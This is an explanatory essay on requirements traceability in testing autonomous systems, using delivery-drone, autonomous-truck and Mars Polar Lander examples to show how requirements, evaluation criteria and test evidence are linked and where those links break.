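# Requirements Traceability in Testing Autonomous Systems, and the Risk of Designers Writing Their Own Evaluation Criteria

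## What requirements do in the testing of autonomous systems

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions in situations its makers did not list beforehand. Examples include self-driving cars and some military drones and submarines. When engineers test such a system, they judge its behaviour against requirements, which are written statements of what the system must do and under what conditions. Requirements traceability is the practice of recording the need behind each requirement and the test that checks it, so that a reader can trace a need to its test or a test back to its need.

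In principle, a company that has never met the customer could build an acceptable system from a good set of requirements, and a test organisation could derive from the same set the tests that show whether the system is acceptable. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes this ideal but notes that in practice engineers can write workable requirements for hardware, power and communications but often cannot do so for autonomous behaviour.

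### Automatic, remotely operated, autonomous

A home thermostat turns the heater on when the room gets cold. It works without a person, but it has one input and a simple rule, so a tester can run the temperature from low to high and see everything the device will ever do. A self-driving car's makers cannot list every mix of snow, slope, light and traffic, so the car has to work out whether there is too much snow to carry on safely, even in a mix that nobody tried.

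Middleton (2021), in *Best Practice for Effective Requirements and Measures for Autonomous Defense Systems*, uses both of these examples and adds military ones. A countermeasures suite that detects a hostile radar and responds with jamming and chaff is like the thermostat. An unmanned submarine that must decide whether an approaching object is an enemy submarine or a pod of whales is like the car. A remotely operated submarine could have the same hull and sonar, but it would send the sonar data to a person on a ship and wait for orders.

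Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, distinguish autonomous systems from other machines using US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of decision-making, which has four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. Orienting means building a picture of the situation, and deciding means identifying possible courses of action and choosing one. A person does both for a remotely operated machine, while a simple automatic device barely has these steps. An autonomous system runs a nontrivial loop of its own and chooses its course of action without direct human instruction.

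Autonomy is a matter of degree. A person may still supervise an autonomous system, as when an operator watches a fleet of warehouse robots and can shut them down. The Department of Defense describes autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine. Artificial intelligence is one means of carrying out that task, so the two terms are not interchangeable.

### From a need to a verdict

To illustrate the vocabulary of testing, suppose that a rural health service's patients wait two days for urgent medicine because the nearest pharmacy is across an estuary. The *operational need* is for these patients to have the medicine in hand within two hours of the prescription. This need does not specify a solution, so a drone, a boat, or a locked cupboard of common medicines in the village might meet it.

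Once the service has chosen a delivery drone, it can write *system requirements*, which state what the whole system must achieve under specified conditions. For example, the drone must carry a package of up to 2 kg as far as 15 km and set it down within 3 m of an agreed spot, by day or night, in winds up to 12 m/s. The distance, darkness and wind are the *operating conditions*, so this requirement does not cover deliveries in a gale.

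A *behaviour requirement* is narrower. It states what the system must decide or do, or never do, in a described kind of situation. For example, a drone must not descend below 10 m while a person or an animal is within 5 m of the landing spot. A *specification* is a document, often referred to in a contract, that sets out the technical requirements and the criteria for determining whether the system meets them. Actual usage is looser. Middleton notes that the US Defense Department has no single definition of "requirement", and that people there use the word for anything from a broad military capability to a line in a developer's contract.

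An *evaluation criterion* is the measure and threshold used to decide whether a test result is acceptable. For the drone, the measure might be the distance from the package to the agreed spot, and the threshold might be that at least 95 of 100 packages land within 3 m. The 3 m comes from the requirement, but somebody had to choose the 95. Choosing 80 or 99 instead would change which drones pass without changing the requirement.

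A *test oracle* is the person, rule or program that decides whether an observed behaviour was correct. The term comes from software testing and is not in the Department of Defense's glossary. A tape measure is enough to judge landing accuracy. It is harder to judge a flight in which the drone arrives over a garden, encounters an inflatable toy rolling about in the wind, and turns for home with the medicine still on board. The behaviour requirement covers only people and animals, so it does not settle whether the drone acted correctly. An evaluator thinking of bystanders would pass the flight, while one thinking of the patient would fail it.

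Tate and Sparrow find the same difficulty in diagnosing why a system is misbehaving. Testers need to record the system's internal states and compare them with a normative model, which is an account of how each module should function. Tate and Sparrow expect such models to be hard to produce, especially for components that learn from data, because their proper function depends on the training as much as on the code.

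*Verification* is checking that a system meets its written specification. *Validation* is checking that a system which meets its specification does what its users need, and the Department of Defense wants that check to happen in the most realistic environment achievable. A system can pass verification and fail validation. Suppose the drone sets 98 packages out of 100 within 3 m of the spot, and so passes verification, but half the patients are bedridden, and their packages lie in the rain until a neighbour gets home. The fault is in the requirement, because someone turned "in hand" into "within 3 m of an agreed spot". Test flights against the specification would not have revealed it, however many were flown.

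### Measures of performance, effectiveness and suitability

US defence testers sort their measures into three kinds, which Middleton defines and which carry over to the drone without trouble.

| Kind of measure | What it captures | For the delivery drone |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | A quantifiable feature of the system itself, such as speed, range or payload | Cruising speed; landing error in metres |
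| Effectiveness | What using the system accomplishes in its expected environment, together with everything it works alongside | Share of patients with medicine in hand within two hours |
| Suitability | Whether people can keep the system supported and ready where it operates | Share of mornings on which a drone is fit to fly; repair hours per hundred flights |

A drone can do well on the first row and badly on the others. It may be fast and accurate but unable to fly two mornings out of five because its batteries charge slowly in the cold. Or it may be ready every morning but reach few patients in time because the pharmacist takes ninety minutes to pack an order. The Department of Defense asks evaluators of autonomous systems to emphasize effectiveness, because these systems are given a whole task to carry out. It would have them judge an AI component inside the system mainly by measures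 of performance.

Autonomy makes testing against requirements harder because the system's perceiving, reasoning and deciding must also be measured. Testers have long practice in measuring weight, speed and explosive force, but Middleton observes that the existing measures for these other abilities came from the assessment of human beings. He imagines an autonomous ground vehicle that has to keep its place in a formation of crewed vehicles. The obvious measure, the percentage of mission time it spends in position, would not show how far out of place the vehicle was, or why. Middleton would instead record the actual spacing, the spacing as the vehicle perceived it, and the status of its safety warnings over time. Testers could then distinguish a vehicle that had misjudged its own position from one that had correctly swerved round an obstacle, although both would score the same percentage.

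If the vehicle was only slightly out of position, Middleton also allows the user to decide that this is not a true deficiency and accept a looser requirement. That could be sensible, but it changes the standard after the result is in, and whether the change is legitimate depends a good deal on who makes it.

### The stages of testing, and who runs them

Testing usually begins with analysis, in which engineers reason about the design on paper or by mathematical proof. Simulation comes next, then tests of single components such as a camera or a battery. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, real hardware runs against a simulated world. A field test runs the whole system outdoors under controlled conditions, and in an operational test the intended users do their real work with it. Monitoring continues once the system is in service. The Department of Defense wants these stages to overlap and the results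 of each to inform the others.

US defence practice broadly divides testing into developmental and operational testing. Contractor and government test teams carry out developmental testing to support the people building the system. Tate and Sparrow reduce its many purposes to three questions: how the system is behaving, why it is misbehaving, and whether it has reached an interim goal. Operational testing asks whether the finished system is effective and suitable. The US Department of Defense's department-wide instruction *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) makes operational test agencies responsible for planning and running these tests. The agencies must test a system representative of the production or fielded version, with trained operators and in realistic conditions, including relevant environmental extremes. According to AcqNotes' *Department of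 Defense Test Organizations*, US law requires these agencies to be separate from the organisation that developed the system.

The division of labour assumes that developmental testers have established how the system performs across its intended conditions by the time operational testers take over. A few scenarios should then be enough to confirm the rest. Tate and Sparrow doubt that this assumption holds for autonomous systems. There are too many possible situations to test one by one, and testers do not know in advance which inputs matter, so they cannot safely infer how the system will behave in situations that fall between those they tested.

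### What leaves with the operator

When a van driver delivers medicine, the health service need only tell her to take it to the address. She will know not to hand the bag to a four-year-old or leave it in a puddle, and she will ring the pharmacy if the house looks empty. The service doesn't have to write any of this down because it hired a sensible adult. A drone will behave this way only if each of these habits is built into it.

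Middleton describes the same shift in weapons and vehicles. Their designers assumed that a soldier or sailor would control them and bring experience to their use. Without that person, the judgement and tactics have to be part of the system itself, so somebody has to state what good judgement and good tactics would be. Military planners write a concept of operations, which describes how people will use a system, but they write it for human readers and leave out whatever those readers can infer. The Department of Defense now asks for those assumptions to be made explicit, because both the designer of the behaviour and the tester need them. The Department adds that responsibility for safety also moves from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester.

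Many of the requirements that have to be written for an autonomous system are prohibitions. Tate and Sparrow give the example of a rifle, whose safety certification covers whether it will explode in the operator's face, burn him in normal use, or fire anywhere other than where he points it. Nobody certifies that the rifle will never be aimed at friendly troops. The army manages that risk by screening and training the people who carry rifles, and it doesn't try to demonstrate that an infantryman will never shoot a civilian. For an autonomous system, someone may well have to produce convincing evidence that it will never shoot a civilian.

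A marksman can show that he can hit a six-inch target at 400 metres by doing it, but showing that something almost never happens takes a great many trials in which it does not happen. Suppose a delivery drone completes *n* independent test deliveries without once descending on a person. Testers can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate per delivery is below *p* only if (1 − *p*)ⁿ is 0.05 or less, which requires *n* to be at least roughly 3/*p*. That means about 3,000 flights without such an incident for a rate of one in a thousand, and about three million for one in a million. The calculation holds only if the test flights have the same mix of gardens, weather and people as the real service. Tate and Sparrow accept that the practical standard is reasonable confidence and not proof, but for catastrophic outcomes they still want a probability with several zeros after the decimal point.

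Keeping a person partly involved does not remove the problem, because sharing control needs its own requirements: who acts first, who may overrule whom, and what information each needs about the other. Tate and Sparrow recall that engineers found it fairly easy to build an early autopilot that could hold a bearing and an altitude, but much harder to work out how the pilot and autopilot should share the flying without occasional crashes.

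People who write requirements for autonomous systems have to spell out what trained operators used to do without being told, before anyone knows what situations the system will meet. The Department of Defense judges that the resulting requirements are often too broad or too narrow, inconsistent, subjective or untestable. It bases this on research and consultation with practitioners, which is decent evidence that the problem is common, but it gives no count of how often it occurs. The problem is plausible because a behaviour that is right in some circumstances is wrong in others, so a complete requirement has to name the circumstances as well as the action. Even for a robot arm reaching past clutter, engineers who try to do this tend to write down far too much or almost nothing.

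A system can still pass a test based on a requirement of that kind. Anyone reading the result therefore has to ask whether each test can be traced back to a need, and who decided what counts as passing.

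## Tracing a requirement from operational need to behaviour

To check whether a test serves a real need, someone has to be able to follow the requirement that links the two. In 1994, Gotel and Finkelstein's *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* defined requirements traceability as the ability to "describe and follow the life of a requirement" both forwards and backwards. That life starts with the requirement's origins, before it is specified, and continues through development to the use of the finished system, including every revision along the way.

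The most commonly cited definition at the time came from a 1984 software standard and made traceability a property of a document. A specification was traceable if the origin of each requirement was clear and later documents could refer to each requirement. Gotel and Finkelstein's definition is more demanding, because a well-organised document doesn't help an engineer who cannot find out why a requirement changed in the third draft.

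The record is made up of *trace links*. Each link connects two items, such as a need and a requirement or a requirement and its test, and includes the reason for the connection. Engineers usually keep the links in a table called a traceability matrix.

### What each direction detects

Tracing forwards from a need shows whether the system was designed and tested to meet it. Suppose the health service with the delivery drone also needs to keep strong painkillers away from people they weren't prescribed for. An engineer traces this need to a system requirement (release the package only to the named patient) and then to a function that checks a code on the patient's phone. She looks for a test of that function and finds none, which shows that the need is untested.

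Tracing backwards starts from something that exists and looks for its justification. Suppose the drone photographs each house before it leaves, but no requirement mentions photographs. Westfall (2006), in *Bidirectional Requirements Traceability*, treats such an element as a sign of either a missing requirement or "gold plating", meaning an addition that nobody asked for. The pharmacy may need proof of delivery and have forgotten to write it down, or a developer may have added the feature because it seemed useful, in which case the service is photographing patients' homes unnecessarily. A test without a parent requirement is also suspect, because it costs money and might fail an acceptable drone.

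Some organisations make tracing in both directions compulsory. NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule in revision D of the agency's software engineering requirements, obliges project managers to record and maintain two-way links. For the three most demanding classes of software, the links have to connect:

- higher-level requirements with software requirements;
- software requirements with system hazards;
- software requirements with parts of the design;
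- parts of the design with code;
- software requirements with the activities that verify them;
- software requirements with non-conformances, which are recorded failures to meet a requirement.

For the less critical Class D, NASA requires projects to trace software requirements only to hazards, verification and non-conformances. A Class D project must therefore show that each requirement has a check, but not where the requirement came from.

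NASA doesn't treat every orphan, meaning an item without a parent, as a mistake. If designers split the software into several programs, those programs need rules for exchanging data, and no customer will have asked for such rules. The team can explain them by tracing them to the design decision that created them. When an orphan turns out to be necessary, the team adds the missing requirement. The links also help when something changes. If the health service tightens the drone's landing accuracy from 3 m to 1 m, the matrix shows which parts of the design and which tests need to be reviewed.

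### The half before the specification

Gotel and Finkelstein based their definition on a year of empirical work with more than 100 practitioners, whose experience ranged from nine months to thirty years. They ran focus groups with 37 people at five sites of one British company, sent out two rounds of questionnaires, sat in on requirements workshops, and reviewed over 100 commercial tools and research products.

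Gotel and Finkelstein (1994) distinguished *post-specification* tracing, which follows a requirement from the specification into design, code and tests, from *pre-specification* tracing, which follows it back to the people, documents and arguments that produced it. Existing tools mainly supported post-specification tracing, but most of the problems that practitioners blamed on poor traceability came from a lack of pre-specification tracing.

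Their explanation is mostly about incentives. The people who would have to record where requirements came from benefit little from doing so and see the work as optional. Some of what they know is tacit. Once the customer has signed the specification, attention moves to later stages of development. The people who will need the history later cannot predict what they will want from it, so they end up asking those who were involved, if they still work there.

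All of this is over thirty years old. Yet *A systematic literature review of pre-requirements specification traceability* (2024), which covers 77 articles published between 1992 and 2022, concludes that pre-specification tracing has still been studied much less than post-specification tracing. This finding is about research, so industrial practice may have improved more than the literature has.

The drone whose packages lie in the rain shows why the neglected half of traceability, the part before the specification, matters. A matrix that begins at the specification would link "within 3 m of an agreed spot" to the landing trials without a gap, and the fault would still be missed. If whoever wrote that requirement had recorded the assumption behind it ("we assume the patient can walk to the garden"), a district nurse could have spotted the fault quickly.

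### An autonomous truck at a stop sign

Autonomous systems need a longer chain, because the system's own decisions come between the requirement and the visible behaviour. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) set out such a chain in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US government. Appendix C, by David Scheidt and Christine Piatko, uses the example of a self-driving tractor-trailer.

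They use "licensure" to mean permission to operate under stated conditions, which widen as evidence of good performance builds up. They model it on the licensing of teenage drivers, who in Maryland may not at first drive alone between midnight and 5 a.m. except for purposes such as work or school. Engineers follow six steps to decide what evidence a truck's licence needs. The table shows these steps for the stop sign example.

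| Step | What the engineers write down | Entry for the stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System specifications | What the whole truck must achieve, with measures and operating conditions | "Follows local traffic laws" (no measure given) |
| 2. Decision requirements | What the truck must decide, from what data, in what environment | Must decide to stop at stop signs |
| 3. Adaptability | What may change around the truck, and how long the requirement will last | Poor light; damaged signs; other drivers; local driving habits |
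| 4. Operational decomposition | What each component must contribute | Locate truck, sign and stop line; plan a path to the line or to the car in front; detect signs, line and cars; track cars |
| 5. Test and evaluation | How to gather evidence about each component | Emulation and laboratory tests of sign detection |
| 6. Dependencies | What quality of data each component needs and supplies | Sign detection at a range of 50 m, and so on |

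The operational need is for goods to reach their destination safely and on time. Scheidt and Piatko first turn this need into measures, such as the difference between predicted and actual arrival times, and conditions, such as a tyre pressure between 50 and 60 psi. They classify the conditions as "suitability", a term Middleton uses differently.

The first link for the stop sign is weak. The sample system specification does not mention stop signs by name, so their natural parent is the line about traffic laws, whose measure is left blank. The neighbouring line on red lights requires the brakes to stop the truck within *n* metres of the light or its road marking. An evaluator could use this measure for stop signs, but would still have to choose *n*.

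The second step separates a decision from its execution. If the truck rolls through a junction, testers need to know whether it never decided to stop, or decided to stop but had bad brakes. Scheidt and Piatko frame each decision as a triple of data, decision and environment. But their measure for the stop sign is that the truck "makes the decision to stop", which repeats the requirement and omits how early the truck must decide. The truck must also move off again if, and only if, the way is clear, but the sample includes no measure for this requirement.

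At the third step, engineers ask what the truck will have to adapt to. Scheidt and Piatko distinguish three levels. Under static uncertainty, the world is unexpected but does not react to the truck, as with a bent sign. Under dynamic uncertainty, other drivers react in predictable ways. Under evolutionary uncertainty, they change their habits over time. The sample entry for this last level compares drivers in Rome with drivers in Columbus. A truck that waits for the gaps drivers leave in Columbus could wait a long time at a junction in Rome. A requirement that was right when someone wrote it may therefore stop being right, so the record has to show how long engineers expect it to hold. Scheidt and Piatko count this among the hardest parts of the process and say it needs much more research.

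The fourth step divides the decision among components, so one requirement to stop becomes separate requirements for localisation (working out where things are), path planning, detection, classification and tracking. The fifth step assigns each component its tests or mathematical proofs. By then, the single line about traffic laws has become a dozen or more items, probably built by different teams. The sixth step is to check that they fit together.

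### Testing whether the links fit

Scheidt and Piatko's dependency table lists what each component needs from the others and what it supplies. The part that matters most at the junction looks like this:

| Component | Input it needs | Output it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Detect stop sign | None listed | Detection above 99.999% at 50 m |
| Localise stop sign | Sign detection of 99.999% at 40 m; truck's own position, error under 1 m² | Sign position, error under 1 m³, at 50 m |
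| Decide to stop | Sign position, error under 2 m³, at 50 m; car detection of 99.999% at 40 m | None listed |
| Detect car | None listed | Car detection of 99.999% at 200 m |
| Track car | Car detection of 99.999% at 150 m | Prediction error under 5 m/s |
| Identify through traffic | Car detection of 99.999% at 190 m; prediction error under 5 m/s | Constraints from traffic, with 100% probability |

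The obvious check compares each component's output with the input required by the component it feeds. Every link in the stop-sign chain passes this check. The sign detector works at 50 m and the localiser requires detections at 40 m, which leaves a margin of 10 m. The localiser supplies a position at 50 m, as the stopping decision requires, and the position is more accurate than necessary. The car detector reaches 200 m, further than any downstream component requires.

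A second check compares each row's required input with its output, and the localiser fails it. The localiser is supposed to give the sign's position at 50 m but requires a detection only at 40 m. It cannot work out the position of a sign that nothing has detected yet, unless it has another source, such as a map, and the table lists none. For a component of this kind, the required input range must be at least as long as the output range.

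Road tests of the complete truck would probably not reveal the fault, because the installed detector works at 50 m and masks it. A purchasing manager might then find a cheaper detector that works only to 40 m. It satisfies the localiser's stated input, so the swap appears safe. Suppose the truck is travelling at 55 km/h, takes half a second to respond and brakes at 3 m/s². It needs about 47 m to stop, so it stops in time if it receives the sign's position at 50 m, but six or seven metres past the sign if it receives the position at 40 m.

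The tracker may have a similar fault. It needs car detections only out to 150 m, while the component that identifies through traffic uses detections at 190 m together with the tracker's predictions. The table gives no range for those predictions, so it is unclear whether they cover the last 40 m, which a car at 25 m/s crosses in 1.6 seconds. Two links are also missing. No row supplies the truck's own position, although the localiser depends on it, and nothing connects the decision to stop with the brakes, although the measure for red lights depends on where the truck ends up.

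Tate and colleagues suggest that automated formal methods could check a well-defined dependency map for such inconsistencies. That seems right for the localiser, where a program only has to compare 40 with 50. The program would first need entries in comparable units, though. An error "under 1 m³" could describe a region 10 m long, 1 m wide and 10 cm high. If the long side lay along the road, that limit would be useless to a truck trying to stop at a line.

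None of these figures describes a real vehicle. Scheidt and Piatko call their tractor-trailer notional, and the table only illustrates the method, so the 40 m may be just a slip. Even so, it is instructive that it went uncorrected in a table of eight short rows, in a document about making dependencies explicit, when the table for a real truck would have thousands.

Operating conditions have to fit too. In another of the appendix's examples, the truck's localisation works in many environments and its path planner can handle rough terrain, but its drivetrain can only handle smooth tarmac. The whole truck is therefore suitable only for smooth tarmac, and the record has to include this restriction at every level above the drivetrain.

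### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, most likely because of a broken link of this kind. The spacecraft had to land without help because radio signals take minutes to travel between Mars and Earth. It came down on a parachute and then on descent engines, which it had to switch off as soon as it touched the ground. A sensor in each of its three legs was meant to detect touchdown.

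The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre that managed the mission, had a special board investigate the loss. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) lists the system requirement for these sensors alongside the software requirements that engineers derived from it. The system requirement was for the lander to sample the sensors 100 times a second, starting before it entered the atmosphere to keep the processor load constant, but not to use the data until it was 12 m above the surface.

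The software requirements kept the sampling rate and the rule that two consecutive positive readings from one working sensor counted as a landing, but left out the instruction to disregard earlier readings. According to JPL, that instruction was meant to protect against false signals, but the system requirement did not describe the signals, and the software designers did not properly account for them.

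Tests showed that when the legs sprang open, high above the ground, the jolt could make a sensor register a touchdown for long enough to pass the two-reading rule. The software would have stored this false touchdown and cut the engines at 40 m, where the flight version began to act on touchdown data. JPL calculated that the lander would then have been descending at about 13 m/s and would have hit the ground at about 22 m/s, against a planned 2.4 m/s. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions* gave equivalent figures of about 130 feet for the engine shutdown and about 50 mph for the crash.

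Nobody can be certain of this, because the lander sent back no data during its descent. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* shows that the JPL board also judged other failures plausible, including a loss of control and terrain too rough for the landing design. Premature shutdown has the best support because engineers could reproduce the false signal on the ground and trace it through the code.

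A matrix could have revealed the omission only if the engineers had split the system requirement into its separate demands (sample at the specified rate, start before entry, ignore the data above 12 m), one of which has no corresponding requirement in the software document. If the matrix lists the system requirement as one item, its row looks complete because the software document covers the other demands.

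Testing did not make up for the gap. Engineers who derived a test only from the software requirements would have had no reason to include a false signal at high altitude. A test with real legs could have exposed the problem. However, Warwick reported in the aviation publication FlightGlobal that the touchdown sensors were wrongly wired during testing, which hid the signals, and that engineers did not repeat the tests with the wiring corrected.

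### Whether trace links help developers

One lost spacecraft does not show that tracing is generally worth the effort. *The benefits of traceability during software implementation* (Mäder, 2015) summarises a controlled experiment in which Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed tested part of that claim. They gave 71 participants real maintenance tasks on two software projects that other people had written. Each participant did half the tasks with trace links and half without.

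Antony's *Requirements Traceability When Maintaining Software* describes the experiment in more detail. The two programs were GanttProject, which schedules projects, and iTrust, which manages medical records. Each had four tasks, taken from real bug reports for GanttProject and from changes between versions of the requirements for iTrust. When participants had links, they could click one to go straight to the relevant code. They sketched their solutions on paper so that typing and programming fluency would count for less, and the experimenters accepted any solution that worked, even if it differed from the original developers' solution.

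| Result over 461 completed tasks | Without trace links | With trace links |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 889 seconds | 678 seconds |
| Correct solutions | 50% | 74% |

Participants with links were 24% faster, saving about three and a half minutes a task. Their share of correct solutions was 24 percentage points higher, an increase of about half. The gain in correctness is more impressive than the gain in speed, because people who work faster often make more mistakes. All but two participants said the links had helped them, though some found them confusing and wanted comments explaining what they were for.

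This is good evidence for a fairly narrow claim. The participants did not know the code, which makes traceability links especially useful, and they were given links that someone else had already made. The experiment did not measure the effort of creating and updating links, or the effect of incorrect ones. It also covered only the downstream half of the chain, from requirements to code, and neither program was an autonomous system. Antony works for itemis, a company that sells traceability tools, though his headline figures match Mäder's.

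Mäder also reports a follow-up study of medium to large open-source projects, which compared how well the existing links supported each component's development with how many defects the component had. He found a significant relationship and concludes that traceability improves quality. I put less weight on this than on the experiment, since careful teams probably both keep better links and write better code.

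### What a complete matrix leaves open

A matrix can have a link recorded for every item even when the requirements are wrong. The drone's faulty landing requirement, for example, would have a link in every cell of its row.

The same goes for the numbers. Suppose an engineer repairs the localiser's row so that every link in the truck's table fits. The chain still depends on a detection rate of 99.999%, and the table doesn't record why that rate was chosen. At exactly that rate, a fleet of 1,000 trucks that each meet 20 stop signs a day would miss a sign about once every five days. That might be tolerable, but only if another component usually catches the error. To decide, someone has to go back to what the public needs from trucks at junctions, and the matrix can help only if it records how the rate was derived from that need.

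NASA met this problem in its reviews of the Orbital Space Plane, a proposed crewed spacecraft. The contractor delivered traceability matrices that did not explain why each requirement existed or which part of the system was responsible for it, and the reviewers could not understand the work from them. Antony's company now warns that AI tools can generate matrices that are complete in structure and correct in their terminology. This makes a complete matrix weaker evidence that anyone thought about its contents.

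Autonomy adds a difficulty because software can correctly implement an algorithm that is inadequate for the conditions. Scheidt and Piatko point out that even if engineers prove that a robot's software correctly implements the path-planning algorithm in its specification, the robot may still fail to find a path for this reason. The weak link is then between the design and what the robot has to achieve, not between the design and the code.

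Checking traceability links cannot reveal a need that nobody wrote down. In one of Tate and colleagues' examples, a package-delivery drone has a licensed localisation algorithm and a licensed path planner that follows major roads and avoids trees and wires. Each component has met its own requirements, but the drone may still fly into a moving car because the planner is licensed only for stationary obstacles.

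## Carrying a requirement through simulation, field trials and service

A link from a requirement to a passed test holds for one version of the system under the conditions of that test. Over a project's life, engineers change the system many times and gather evidence about it in different ways, from mathematical proofs to records of everyday use. They can combine this evidence only if all of it concerns the same requirement.

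*Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS* (Agrawal, Zech and Vierhauser, 2024) proposes a way to carry a requirement through successive stages of testing for small drones. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment.) One requirement in the paper is that a drone shall complete a flight through several waypoints in wind gusts. The paper turns this into properties that a program can check: gusts of up to 23 mph, and a deviation from the planned path of less than 5%. The requirement is then tested at four levels of realism: single components, simulation, simulation with the real flight controller connected, and outdoor flights. Testers reuse the mission and the monitoring scripts where possible, so a change in the result should reflect the added realism rather than a new way of measuring. They start at the lowest level because a crash in simulation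 injures nobody.

The monitoring scripts are needed because common simulators report only whether a run finished. A drone that was blown far off course but eventually reached its last waypoint would count as a success.

The test record must also include the actual wind speed, because "up to 23 mph" includes still air and an outdoor flight on a calm day would satisfy the property as written. Agrawal and colleagues treat flying in gusts and avoiding obstacles as two separate requirements, and cite both to support a claim that the drone will not collide with anything in a dense environment in 23 mph gusts. Their obstacle property specifies that 40% of the space is occupied but does not specify a wind speed. A drone could therefore pass both tests and still hit a wall when a gust pushes it sideways in a narrow street. They have tried the process only in a preliminary way, on their own drones,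 and report no measured benefit.

### What the record has to hold

At every stage, the record needs to include the requirement version, the system version, the operating conditions, the measure, the threshold and the result. The table below lists these for the delivery drone's landing requirement, with invented results. Every row uses version 2 of the requirement, which is to land within 3 m of the agreed spot, by day or night, in winds up to 12 m/s. The threshold is 95% of landings in every row except the proof.

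| Stage | System version | Conditions covered | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Guidance software 1.4 | Steady wind up to 12 m/s; position error assumed under 1 m | Largest possible landing error | 2.6 m |
| Simulation | Software 1.4; simulator 3.0 | Day and night; gusts up to 12 m/s | Landings within 3 m | 19,700 of 20,000 |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Software 1.4 on the real flight computer; simulator 3.0 | Day and night; gusts up to 12 m/s | Landings within 3 m | 491 of 500 |
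| Field trial | Software 1.4; two drones | Daylight; winds of 2 to 9 m/s | Landings within 3 m | 98 of 100 |
| Service | Software 1.4 to 1.6; twelve drones | Day and night; winds up to 12 m/s | Landings within 3 m | 3,870 of 4,000 |

Every row passes, but the conditions column shows that nobody landed the drone outdoors at night or in winds above 9 m/s before patients began to rely on it. The health service had only simulation results for those conditions. The proof assumes a position error under 1 m, which somebody has to check among trees and buildings.

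The service row has a different fault, because it mixes three software versions. If version 1.6 made 400 of the deliveries and set down only 340 packages within 3 m, it would be failing at 85%, although the overall rate for the row is nearly 97%.

In *Advancing DOD Test & Evaluation Through a System Profile*, Colombi, Jacques and Stern (2025) put a record of this kind in the same computer model that engineers use for design. They tried this on a six-rotor drone that students at the US Air Force Institute of Technology had built to inspect buildings. Each technical measure has a threshold, a desired value, a current value, a rating and a date. Each test point, or single run, has a date, the drone's configuration, the measured response and a verdict, which may be "inconclusive". The drone had to stay airborne for 15 minutes. The first flight was inconclusive because the team cautiously brought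 the drone back while its battery voltage was still high. The second lasted 14 minutes and failed, and the third passed.

Separate entries let an evaluator see the failure before the pass, which a record of only the current value would hide. They also show how far the team let the battery run down on each flight. Endurance depends on that cut-off, so the record should include it as well as the number of batteries. The project had only 17 test points and no comparison team working from ordinary documents, so it shows that such a record is workable but not how much time it saves or how many errors it prevents.

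### How many trials 99.999% takes

Verifying a 95% threshold takes at most a few hundred field trials. The self-driving truck's sign detector had to reach 99.999%, which takes far more trials to verify.

The condition for the delivery drone's incident-free flights, (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, applies here with a failure rate *p* of 0.00001. For 95% confidence, testers therefore need this many trials without a failure:

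*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99999) ≈ 299,600

If each trial takes ten minutes, 299,600 trials take about 50,000 hours, or nearly six years of non-stop testing with one vehicle. A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 474,000. A system that fails once in a million trials, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299,600 trials, so a rule that allows no failures would often reject a good system.

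As with the drone, the trials must also resemble real service. Driving past the same stop sign 299,600 times in sunny weather mostly shows that the truck can detect that sign. If the public needs 99.999% in snow as well as on average, testers need another 299,600 trials in snow.

Simulation makes testing on this scale practical. A thousand copies of the simulator, each running ten times faster than real time, would finish the 50,000 hours in five hours. If the decision software runs only in real time, as some does, the same work takes about two days.

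The Department of Defense accordingly recommends large batches of simulated runs to find the conditions in which a system reliably succeeds, reliably fails or could do either. Testers then use their expensive live trials on the uncertain conditions, because they learn little from a trial whose result they can predict. The live trials are then no longer a random sample of what the system will meet in service, so testers cannot simply enter the number of trials into the formula. They first need to know how often each condition occurs in service so that they can weight it by that frequency.

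### Validating the simulator

A run of 299,600 faultless simulated trials supports a claim of 99.999% about the simulated world. To extend that claim to the real world, the record must also link the simulator version to evidence that it represents the relevant conditions. For example, Agrawal and colleagues point out that two popular drone simulators, Gazebo and AirSim, offer constant wind or statistical turbulence but do not model how buildings and terrain redirect wind. A drone could therefore fly faultlessly through a simulated city street because the simulator omits the gusts that buildings cause.

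Counting successes in field trials cannot close this gap, because three hundred faultless flights support a success rate of only about 99%. Testers learn more from each flight if they compare measured quantities, and the Department of Defense advises them to compare the variability as well as the average.

To see how much the variability matters, suppose that a drone's deviation from its path is normally distributed and averages 2% both in simulation and outdoors, but its standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points in simulation and 1.0 outdoors. The drone then exceeds the 5% limit about once in 110,000 simulated flights, which satisfies a 99.999% requirement, but about once in 740 real flights, which is far too often to satisfy it. Fifty field flights would have a 93% chance of all passing, but their measurements would very likely show the wider spread. They would not reveal a cause of failure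 that is absent from both the simulator and those fifty flights, such as radio interference near an airport.

When live results contradict simulation, the Department of Defense expects that the simulator's models or assumptions are usually at fault. It wants engineers to repair the model and rerun the affected batches.

The student project shows how this can go wrong. Its simulation predicted 19.8 minutes of flight on two batteries, and the team chose two batteries over three partly for that reason. On the flight that failed, the drone flew for 14 minutes. The team recorded the simulator's error but gave it low priority, and had not corrected it when Colombi and colleagues wrote up the project. This may have done little harm, since the drone had already flown by then, but the next team to use the model to choose batteries would need to see the record of the error.

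### When something changes

A link becomes suspect when the item at either end changes or when the conditions it depends on change. The amount of testing that engineers must then repeat varies greatly.

| What changes | Links that become suspect | What engineers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, from 3 m to 1 m | Requirement to its design and its test results | Re-score the stored distances; fly again where the record says only "pass" |
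| Wind limit, from 12 to 15 m/s | Requirement to its tests; simulator to its field evidence | Run trials between 12 and 15 m/s and check the simulator there |
| Code that is isolated from flight control | That code to its own tests | Repeat those tests and confirm that the isolation holds |
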